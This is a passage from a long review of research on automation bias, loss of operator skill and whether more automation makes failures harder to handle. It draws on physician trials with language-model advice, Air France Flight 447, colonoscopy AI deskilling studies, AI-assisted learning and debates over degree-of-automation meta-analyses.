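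Teaching crews to rely on themselves is not enough either. The US Navy's Aegis system has similar capabilities, but the Navy's training and doctrine favour human decisions. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, which carried Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly tracked the aircraft as climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported it as a military aircraft descending towards them.

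### Wrong advice from language models

Unlike a Patriot operator, a doctor who consults a language model usually has no second task, and she can reread the advice with the facts of the case in front of her. She should therefore be fairly safe from automation bias caused by divided attention. But the model also gives reasons, which the students' monitor did not, and they may persuade her when they are wrong.

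*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the recommendations unaltered. For the other group, the researchers planted serious errors in three of the six. About 70% of participants in both groups looked at the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

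Reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning. Scores averaged 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

The errors lowered the physicians' scores despite their training, and the average understates the effect of each error because only half the cases contained one. If the whole difference came from those three cases, the physicians scored about 28 points lower on them.

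The control group in this trial, however, had good advice, whereas Skitka's had none. Part of the gap between the two groups may therefore come from lacking good advice rather than from following flawed advice. A physician who ignored the flawed advice completely would score the same as he would have alone, but he would still fall behind a colleague whom good advice had helped, and that difference would count as automation bias. Adding a third group with no advice would have separated the two effects.

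*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations from an AI other than a language model made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Showing clinicians a visual explanation of the AI's output did not remove the effect.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) followed up with 72 physicians who had also had AI training. All of them received advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three of six cases. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light rating its answer to each case, based on ratings from three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

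The physicians may have used the light as a prompt to think harder about doubtful answers, or they may have just deferred to it. If they deferred, the trial replaced reliance on one machine with reliance on four. The gain would be just as large either way, but it would not last if the light were wrong in the same cases as the advice.

Advice can also mislead people who do check it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an AI assistant's answer and the sources it cited, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The assistant led them to correct 110 wrong answers and to change 23 right answers to wrong ones.

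In 48 decisions, the physician's first answer was right and the assistant's was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought no source supported the assistant, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

Chanda and colleagues argue that the physicians did not defer blindly. Across all 48 decisions, they kept their correct answer 64.6% of the time, whereas blind deference would have pushed that figure towards zero. They also adopted the assistant's correct answer in 64.3% of the decisions where they had first been wrong. They were sensible to follow the assistant more readily when its evidence looked good, because the assistant was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found a supporting source and on 65.8% of the others. This approach failed when a source appeared to support a wrong answer.

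These physicians looked at the evidence, thought about it and concluded that it supported the machine's advice, which doesn't quite fit any of Manzey's three routes. Operators in the life-support simulation could not honestly have reached that conclusion, because the readings always contradicted the false diagnosis. An operator using a language model may be checking its advice against evidence that the model itself selected.

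The study was not randomised, though, and the figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions. The questions on which a source seemed to support a wrong answer may have been the hardest. Physicians who already trusted the assistant may also have read its sources more generously, so their trust may have affected how they saw the evidence, as well as the reverse.

The overall rate of harm can look very small when a system is rarely wrong. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomised crossover trial of an AI aid for reading lung tissue, pathologists harmfully adopted a wrong AI output in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the aid was wrong in only 120 observations, so the rate of harmful adoption when it was wrong was 10%. A hospital deciding whether to buy the aid needs the overall rate, but judging whether pathologists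 can catch its mistakes requires the 10% figure.

If doctors reliably caught a model's errors and benefited from its strengths, a doctor with a model should outperform the model alone. Trials have not shown this consistently. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion first or second. Doctors with AI were not clearly better than the AI alone. Skitka's students had likewise scored nearly the same as their monitor.

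How often people accept wrong advice varies widely, from 65% of wrong instructions in Skitka's experiment to 12.5% of participants in Manzey's second one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, links such variation to the task and the user. It cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions in a labelling task. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, and when they viewed AI favourably.

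In the life-support experiments, participants also checked less when checking took more effort. They made 97.6% of the necessary checks when a diagnosis took two readings to verify, but 91.1% when they also had to intervene in the system and watch what happened. On these more difficult faults, participants whose aid would carry out the repair for them skipped the most checks. When they skipped checks, they usually still opened the readings but did not intervene in the system.

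## Loss of skill and judgement when routine decisions are automated

An operator who overrules a machine has to know the job well enough to see that the machine is wrong and to do better. Operators gain this knowledge largely by doing the routine work that automation takes over.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the problem in process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge argued that designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave operators with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. Operators must also take over when the automation fails. By then something is usually wrong with the process, so they need more skill than usual even though they have had less practice.

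Automating the routine part of a job can make the difficult part harder. An operator who adjusts a boiler's temperature by hand dozens of times a week learns how quickly the boiler responds, and can use that knowledge when a valve sticks. If a computer makes the adjustments, the operator has to deal with the stuck valve without that knowledge.

Bainbridge distinguished manual skill from the thinking an operator needs to diagnose a fault. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few well-judged actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects repeatedly. A former expert who has only been watching may control the process like a beginner, and then can't easily tell whether a swinging gauge shows a fault in the plant or the effect of his own clumsy correction.

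Operators need to know how the plant works to diagnose a problem, and people recall knowledge more easily when they use it often. Bainbridge compared unused knowledge to a school subject that someone passed an exam in and hasn't thought about since. An operator who has lost this knowledge may have every current reading and no longer remember what the readings imply. Endsley studied a different loss, that of awareness, in which an operator may know the plant thoroughly but not its current state.

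Other operators never acquire the skill. The people supervising automated plants in 1983 had often run them by hand, and Bainbridge reported a concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators would not have. If that concern was right, an automated plant could run safely for years and become more dangerous only when its older staff retired.

Bainbridge's paper is mainly an argument. The studies of manual control she cited compared experienced operators with inexperienced ones and did not follow experts as they lost practice. The National Research Council also relied on inference. It reported no direct evidence of manual skill loss in 1997, then inferred such a loss a year later.

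### How fading skill can increase reliance

Lee and Moray found that operators tended to use automation when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves. This suggests that a loss of skill could be self-reinforcing. An operator who leaves more work to the machine gets less practice, so her skill declines. She notices that she is slower or makes more mistakes, loses confidence and leaves still more to the machine. Each decision to rely on it may be sensible, since by then the machine is better than she is, but she ends up unable to take over from it.

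Some operators resist automation. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She linked this to the importance workers place on skill, which gives them status and the assurance that they could take over if necessary.

The cycle also depends on operators noticing that they have become worse at the task. If they don't notice, they stay confident and may take over when they are no longer fit to. Their employer gets no warning either, because the automated system keeps producing good work.

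Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) describe in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* an accounting firm that had used software for years to automate its fixed-asset accounting, which records the value of things like buildings and equipment as they age. The staff had been responsible for the results all along, but they discovered only when the firm stopped using the software that they no longer understood the task well enough to do it properly.

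Rinta-Kahila and colleagues argue that relying on the software made both staff and managers complacent. They paid less attention to what the software was doing, did less to maintain their own competence and checked the results less carefully. Their understanding declined, which made them rely on the software more. Nobody had much reason to notice this while the software worked.

The study covers one firm and relies largely on what people said afterwards. Nobody tested the accountants before the software arrived, so the study can't measure how much they forgot. It provides better evidence that an organisation can lose knowledge without realising it than it does of how fast individuals lose skill.

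AI agents could create another feedback loop, because developers often train them on people's feedback. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this training may reinforce poor oversight. For example, if programmers who can no longer judge an agent's code keep approving it, their approvals may train the next version to write more code like it. Mitchell and colleagues did not test this prediction.

### Which skills airline pilots keep

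Some skills fade faster than others. In an experiment published in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly by instruments and retested them after four months without flying. The participants could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well if they had learned these skills thoroughly, but they had become significantly worse at remembering procedures and at other mental parts of the job.

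Airline pilots keep flying, but automation does much of the work. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The seven captains and nine first officers averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. Each flew with another 747 pilot who carried out routine tasks on request but didn't point out problems or suggest solutions.

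To test handling, the researchers had the pilots fly an arrival, an approach and an abandoned landing with different amounts of help. Sometimes the pilots flew by hand with an autothrottle managing the engines and a flight director, a display that shows which way to move the controls. At other times they flew from the basic instruments, with no flight director or autopilot. The researchers counted it as an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude.

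The pilots mostly flew well. During the arrival they missed 4 of 48 assigned speeds on autopilot, 11 of 48 when flying by hand with the flight director, and 7 of 48 when flying by hand without it, but these differences were not statistically significant. During the abandoned landing, however, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds with the flight director and only 2 of 32 without it.

Rusty manual flying skills can't explain why pilots did worse with more automation. Casner and colleagues had already seen signs in the arrival results that the autothrottle, or pilots' understanding of it, might cause trouble when the autopilot was off. Sharing control with a machine may be a separate skill, which pilots seldom practise if they usually fly with all the automation on or all of it off.

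The pilots had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally does for them than with handling the aircraft. When they had to navigate by radio beacons without the flight management computer, 15 of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly and 15 reached it. But they missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of 4,686 feet. In the handling tests, pilots who missed an assigned altitude during the arrival were off by an average of less than 1,000 feet.

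Casner and colleagues also disabled the warnings of instrument failures without telling the pilots. They then made the pilot's own heading indicator or altimeter give false readings, or blocked the system that measures airspeed so that every airspeed display was wrong. Pilots had more frequent and more serious problems with recognising these failures and navigating than with handling the aircraft.

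This looks like the pattern Mengelkoch and his colleagues found, but the pilots may have navigated worse because they had practised it less, not because mental skills fade faster. Eleven of the 16 said they at least sometimes flew by hand with the flight director on to keep their skills sharp, while none said they practised navigating by beacons alone. The 1971 experiment is better evidence on whether mental skills fade faster, since its participants stopped practising both kinds of skill. Casner and colleagues also had no earlier test of the same pilots, so they could show that some skills were now poor but not how much the pilots had lost.

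About every two minutes, the researchers asked the pilots what they were thinking about. The pilots' thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time on autopilot, 11.7% when they flew by hand with the flight director, and 6.9% when they flew by hand without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at the mental tasks when it was off.

One possible reason is that a pilot can keep practising in her head, for example by working out when to begin the descent and comparing her answer with the computer's. But weak skills may also cause inattention, because a pilot who is already poor at navigation may find it harder to follow what the computer is doing and so let her mind wander.

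### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009, five years before Casner and colleagues published their study, the crew of an Air France Airbus A330 faced a real failure of the airspeed instruments. They were flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, with two co-pilots at the controls while the captain rested. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with less protection against dangerous manoeuvres.

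The official account is the *Final Report* (2012) of the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau. The pilot flying raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed. Within a minute of the autopilot disconnecting, the aircraft was outside the range of speeds and angles at which it could fly safely. It stalled, meaning that the airflow over the wings could no longer hold it up. To recover, the crew had to lower the nose. The stall warning sounded, but neither co-pilot mentioned it, and the captain did not identify the stall when he returned to the cockpit. The aircraft fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard.

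Before the crash, the pilot handled the aircraft poorly and struggled to keep it steady. But the investigators' findings on training suggest that the co-pilots may never have had the skill they needed, rather than having forgotten it. They had practised stalls in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions when they first learned to fly the Airbus A320. Those exercises took place at low altitude, and the trainees knew that a stall warning was coming. Pilots did not fly by hand at high altitude, where the margin between normal flight and a stall is much smaller.

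The co-pilots also failed to work out what was happening. They realised that they had lost their speed indications but did not connect this with the procedure for handling that failure. The pilot flying may have thought the aircraft was going too fast, partly because he mistook the shaking of a stall for the effects of high speed. He may also have followed the flight director, which had reappeared and was indicating a nose-up attitude. If so, deference to automated advice contributed to the confusion. The stall warning stopped and started, and other alarms competed with it for the crew's attention.

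The accident shows that qualified pilots can be unable to do what a sudden handover requires. It also undermines the safety planners' assumption that pilots would still recognise an approaching stall and recall the right response despite hardly ever meeting one. It can't show that years of using automation had eroded these pilots' ability, because the investigators had no measurements of how well they would have handled a high-altitude stall earlier in their careers, and no similar crew with more hand-flying experience to compare them with.

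### Colonoscopists who work without AI

Medicine has a record of how the same people performed before and after automation arrived, which the accident investigators lacked. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen. The standard measure of a doctor's work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

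In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. It then switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre afterwards, while the doctors got used to the system.

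The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It fell at all four centres, and the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

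However, the doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't capture. The later period also fell mostly in winter, and *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation as a possible explanation.

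The results with AI give another reason for caution. After its introduction, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the patients they examined with AI. That is higher than the 22.4% they achieved without it, but still lower than the 28.4% they had achieved before the system arrived. If the later patients simply had fewer adenomas, both rates would fall. If the doctors had become worse, both rates could also fall, with the AI making up for only part of the loss. (The decline with AI was not statistically significant after adjustment.)

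Budzyń and colleagues favour the second explanation. They suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI, because doctors in those trials were also using AI on other patients and may have become worse at working without it. That could be true, but their own study can't distinguish a loss of skill from a change in the patients.

They also mention regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high result to be followed by a more ordinary one. This could explain why the two centres with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest falls, of 8.4 and 12.1 percentage points. It is a weaker explanation for a decline at all four centres, unless their combined rate was unusually high to begin with.

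Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time for someone with decades of experience to forget how to recognise an adenoma, particularly if she still works without AI on some days. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they worked without AI. That would be closer to complacency than to skill decay. The difference matters because a doctor can start looking carefully again at once, but would have to relearn a lost skill.

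In a letter about the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed that doctors may shift their effort when AI takes over part of a task, searching each image less intently but taking more care to expose the whole surface of the bowel. This trade would be reasonable only while the AI was on. The study didn't measure how thoroughly doctors exposed the bowel, so it can't show whether they made such a trade.

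The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy barely changed, from 0.062 to 0.063, and doctors found six cancers before AI was introduced and eight after. This suggests that any extra misses were mostly of less dangerous growths, but advanced ones are too rare for a study of this size to confirm this. In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, and that trials should determine whether the effect is real.

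### Did later studies find the same decline?

Two other studies did not find this loss of skill. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed a Japanese hospital that installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, so doctors worked both with and without it for three years. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the AI arrived improved even in the rooms without it. Those who had been less good neither improved nor declined in those rooms.

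Three years is a much better test of lasting effects than three months, but it also gives doctors time to improve for other reasons. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so it can't show how much its participants would have improved without it. A larger gain from experience could hide a small loss from AI. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), called the results reassuring but noted that the study came from a single centre and that the team included developers of the AI system.

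Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, objected that the group examined without AI had more dangerous growths. They suggested that AI distracts doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese team reported invasive cancer rates of 1.8% without AI and 0.7% with it, but attributed the difference to small numbers and unmeasured differences between patients.

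Those percentages are probably shares of the growths found, not of the patients. The counts were 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, which would be 1.3% and 0.7% of the patients in each group, still a large difference. For high-grade adenomas, the counts were much closer, at 79 and 72. This dispute is about what doctors miss while AI is on, so it isn't evidence about whether they lose skill. It does show a weakness in the detection rate, which counts a patient with one tiny adenoma the same as a patient with a large and dangerous one.

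The most direct test of what happens when doctors lose access to AI is a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). (Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.) The researchers recorded how often each of 13 doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more during colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after it was removed.

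The six experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed. None of the changes was significant. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors still used AI on some days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. They suggest that any harm may disappear once the AI is gone.

That would fit a lapse of attention better than a loss of skill. But Okumura's doctors also alternated between working with and without AI, and they did not decline. Differences between the Polish and Norwegian studies might also explain the results without any temporary effect:

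- The Norwegian measure ignored polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, so it could have missed a decline in finding small adenomas.
- AI did not help the experienced Norwegian doctors find more polyps, which may mean that they never relied on it much.
- The Norwegian study could not rule out a modest decline. Its confidence interval for the experienced doctors is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%.

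A better trial would test doctors without AI, both during a period when they use it for other patients and after they have stopped using it, and compare them with doctors who have never used it. A decline only during the period of use would suggest that the doctors were paying less attention, while one that lasted for months afterwards would suggest that they had lost skill. None of the three studies did this, so the evidence that AI makes experienced colonoscopists worse is still weak, and there is no good evidence that the effect is permanent.

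### People who learn with AI

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who use AI agents while learning a task may never develop the knowledge they would need to step in. Experts can have the same problem when they work slightly outside their field, such as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write code in an unfamiliar language.

Seven of the 13 Norwegian doctors were relatively inexperienced, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. They found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of patients before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after it was removed. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors, the odds of finding such a polyp after removal were almost the same as before AI. The AI therefore helped these doctors while they used it, but they were not measurably better or worse at finding polyps afterwards.

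The lack of change is less reassuring than it sounds, because learners should improve, and the last phase came on average about a year and a half after the first. If these doctors would have improved in that time without AI, then AI may have held them back. The study had no comparison group of doctors learning without AI, and three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

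*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which nearly a thousand secondary school pupils in Turkey practised mathematics and then took an exam without help. Pupils who practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 did 48% better on the practice problems than pupils who had only their notes and textbooks, but 17% worse on the exam. Pupils who used a version that gave hints instead of answers did even better in practice and about as well as the textbook group on the exam.

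Shen and Tamkin (2026), who worked with the AI company Anthropic, found a similar effect in adults. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, they asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, those who had used the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others. The group with the assistant had not finished the tasks significantly faster.

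These experiments are much stronger evidence than the colonoscopy studies that AI caused the difference, because participants were randomly assigned to receive help or not. But they measured what people had learned, and did so soon afterwards. They can't show that AI erodes a skill someone already has, or that the learners would still have been behind a year later.

The difference between the two chatbots suggests that the effect depends on how much thinking the learner still has to do. A pupil who copies an answer can skip the reasoning that the exam will test, while one who gets a hint still has to do most of it. The Norwegian doctors were more like the pupil who gets a hint. The AI could draw their attention to a possible polyp, but they still had to steer the camera, expose the bowel wall and decide whether the marked spot was a polyp.

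## Whether more automation makes failures harder to handle

The Turkish pupils' two chatbots differed in how much of the thinking they took over. A well-known prediction among researchers is that as automation takes over more of a task, people perform better with less effort while it works, but cope worse when it fails. Christopher Wickens, who chaired the National Research Council panel, calls this the lumberjack effect. His slides for a NASA talk, *The higher the tree, the harder it falls* (2021), compare automation to a tree, which helps while it stands but does more harm when it falls if it is taller.

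Endsley and Kiris had found that people who only watched made decisions more slowly, but the panel's curve showing a rise in response times during recovery was still hypothetical. Researchers disagree about whether each increase in automation makes recovery worse, and whether this happens to trained professionals as well as to students in a laboratory.

### How stage and level make up the degree of automation

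Sheridan's ten-level scale mainly describes how a machine chooses an action. In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided the whole task into four stages, any of which a machine can take over. In a hospital, they might look like this:

- **Gathering information:** a monitor alerts a nurse to an abnormal heart rate.
- **Analysing it:** a program combines the patient's symptoms into a diagnosis.
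- **Choosing:** the program recommends a treatment.
- **Acting:** a pump delivers the drug.

Each stage has its own level of automation. For example, a program could make the diagnosis without human help, while the doctor alone chose the treatment. One system has a higher degree of automation than another if it does more at some stage, or extends to a later stage, without doing less anywhere else.

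This only ranks systems, so researchers can say that one is more automated than another, but not that it is twice as automated. Some pairs can't be ranked. For example, one program might make the diagnosis on its own and leave the treatment to the doctor, while another only suggests a diagnosis and a treatment. The first does more of the analysis, but the second also helps with the later stage of choosing a treatment, so neither is more automated than the other.

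### The 2014 meta-analysis

Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey tested the prediction in 2014 by combining 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, summarise the result as support for the prediction. (DOA stands for degree of automation.)

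Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the team worked with rankings. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by outcome, giving tied ranks to outcomes that did not differ significantly. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings that runs from −1 to +1. If an experiment compared three aids and performance after a failure got significantly worse with each increase in automation, its tau would be −1. Finally, they averaged the taus across experiments.

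| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit in routine work is clear, but the evidence on failures is weaker. The p-value is 0.031 from a one-sided test, which tests only for an effect in the predicted direction. The team had predicted a decline, so a one-sided test is defensible, but an ordinary two-sided test would give about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

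The average also obscures differences between the experiments. In five of the nine, people did worse after a failure when the automation had done more, with taus from −0.33 to −1. The other four found no such decline.

The team thought the difference might depend on whether the machine chose the action. In six of the 18 experiments, some people had an aid that only gathered or analysed information, while others had one that also chose or carried out an action. In these six, more automation went with better routine performance (average tau +0.68) and worse performance after a failure (−0.90). The team concluded that people become much more vulnerable to failures when a machine takes over the choice, probably because making choices keeps them aware of the situation.

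The −0.90 figure is less reliable than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured manual performance after a failure. Juliane Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey ran both, and one was the life-support study by Manzey and colleagues. The boundary between analysing and choosing fits the memory research, but the evidence for a steep drop there comes from this one group.

A designer also can't decide from rankings whether extra automation is worth having. That depends on the size of its benefit in normal work and of its harm when it fails, and tau doesn't measure either. Suppose a more automated system saves an hour of work on every shift, but each failure wastes 300 more hours than it would have under the old system. The new system is worth installing if it fails less than about once in 300 shifts.

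### Two experiments that draw the line elsewhere

Kaber and Endsley tested an unusually wide range of automation in an experiment in which students cleared coloured boxes from a screen. The researchers divided the task into monitoring the display, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. They assigned each job to the student, the computer or both, in ten combinations.

Even while the automation worked, more of it did not always improve performance. Kaber and Endsley found that students dealt with the most boxes when they planned and chose for themselves and the computer helped carry out the decision, and with fewer when they and the computer generated the options together.

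*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reported that students recovered worse from failures if the computer had been implementing the decisions. But when the computer had been selecting the options, they had a lower workload and better situation awareness. This is almost the opposite of what one would expect from the boundary between analysing and choosing.

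The task may explain part of the difference. Clearing boxes is repetitive work against the clock, so students whose computer did the clearing lost practice at a large part of the job. Choosing which box to clear next is a small decision compared with diagnosing a fault in a life-support system. In the meta-analysis, this experiment's tau for performance after a failure was 0.03, practically zero. A single ranking of automation can miss such effects because it treats help with choosing and help with acting as different amounts of the same thing.

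*Effects of Automation Types on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness and Performance* (Sethumadhavan, 2009) compared the four stages more directly. Sethumadhavan trained 72 people to use a simple air traffic simulator and gave each of them one kind of help. According to AviationPros (2009), one group saw aircraft altitudes in different colours, and a second saw possible collisions highlighted. A third group also received recommendations for avoiding them, and for the fourth group the system resolved them automatically.

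When the automation failed, the people with coloured altitudes detected an upcoming collision significantly faster than each of the other groups. They had also been better at recreating the aircraft's positions and other details from memory when the simulation froze. Sethumadhavan then gave the participants another scenario with a failure, expecting them to be more cautious, but those with more automation were still less aware and slower to detect the problem.

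The results support the general prediction, but the important change came when automation went from gathering information to analysing it, one stage earlier than in the meta-analysis. People whose system only highlighted possible collisions were slower, even though they still had to decide what to do about them. This makes sense for this task, because participants had to detect a collision themselves after the failure, which the system had previously done for them.

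Sethumadhavan also found statistical evidence that lower awareness accounted for the slower detection. Her dissertation, *Effects of Levels of Automation on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness*, specifies that this was awareness of the aircraft's altitude and destination. This supports Endsley's explanation better than simply finding low awareness and slow responses together. But the least automated group's display used colours that drew attention to altitude, so their better awareness of it may have come partly from the colours and not only from doing more of the work.

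### The nuclear operators

Of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis, 15 used novices (14 used students and one used Air Force personnel new to the task) and three used experts. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, therefore tested the prediction with licensed nuclear operators in a full simulation of a power plant.

Eight crews each worked through procedures for testing the plant's pressure relief system by hand and with three different degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. During the test, which took about half an hour, one relief valve stuck open, and the crew were supposed to close another valve to block the leak. Later, a fault elsewhere in the plant and then an automatic reactor shutdown made the stuck valve a problem again.

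Jamieson and Skraaning found no significant effect of automation on crews' workload or how well they handled the failure. Situation awareness increased with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The researchers advised designers to be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex workplaces.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the study had not properly tested the prediction. They objected mainly that the valve had failed, not the procedure system. A system that helps people manage faults might well keep helping when a valve sticks, and a more automated system may help more. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when people lose that help or are misled by it.

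The objection is reasonable, but it leaves out part of what happened in the simulator. Because the valve had not closed, the procedure system could not continue, and the crew had to deal with a problem the system could not solve. Operators often face automation failures of this kind. On Air France Flight 447, for example, the original fault was in the airspeed probes, not the autopilot. A definition that excluded such cases would leave out accidents the research is supposed to explain.

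Wickens and colleagues also criticised the measure of awareness, which compared operators' ratings of how important various readings were with experts' judgements. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The criticism is persuasive because the operators gave their ratings after each scenario and could have relied on general knowledge of the plant. The rise in awareness is therefore weak evidence against the lumberjack effect.

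The operators themselves reported more trouble with being out of the loop as automation increased. Wickens and colleagues thought Jamieson and Skraaning had given these reports too little weight. Jamieson and Skraaning have since suggested that the operators may have been reacting to an unfamiliar system or simply disliked it.

Two other objections were that eight crews may be too few to reveal a real difference, and that the study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and handling failures. The second objection matters less, because researchers don't need to know how well people did routine work to test whether they handle failures worse with more automation.

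Jamieson and Skraaning kept their conclusion in their reply, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). To address the shortage of data, they added results from two more scenarios and again found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). They estimated the statistical power of this larger analysis at 94%, so it would very probably have detected an effect of the size they assumed, but it could have missed a smaller one.

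The reanalysis makes a large effect in these scenarios less likely, but it does not address the objection about what failed. It also does not show that the later failures surprised the crews. Every crew met a stuck valve in all four conditions, and after the first they had reason to expect another. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that crews still varied widely in whether and when they found the remedy. That variation shows that the problem remained difficult, but crews could have found it difficult even if they expected it.

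Tao found a different effect on situation awareness in another study of nuclear procedures, which compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures. More automation improved performance and reduced mental workload, but lowered situation awareness. Realistic work therefore does not reliably prevent people from losing awareness.

### Why the two sides disagree

Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts go beyond their own experiment. In an earlier exchange they argued, following the sociologist Charles Perrow, that simple and complex technological systems differ in kind. If they are right, more experiments with coloured boxes would not help predict what happens in a reactor control room, no matter how consistent the results.

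Wickens and colleagues accept that the meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, and they call the question open. They point out that aviation accident reports often identify the same problems as the laboratory studies. But as with Flight 447, investigators can't compare the crew with a similar one that had less automation.

Expertise could also affect the result in either direction. Licensed operators know the plant well and have run procedures by hand for years. That experience may help them handle a failure when they have used a new aid for only an hour or two. The lumberjack effect is more worrying for people who have used automation for so long that they rarely do the work themselves. An experiment that introduces experts to a new system can't show how they would cope after five years with it.

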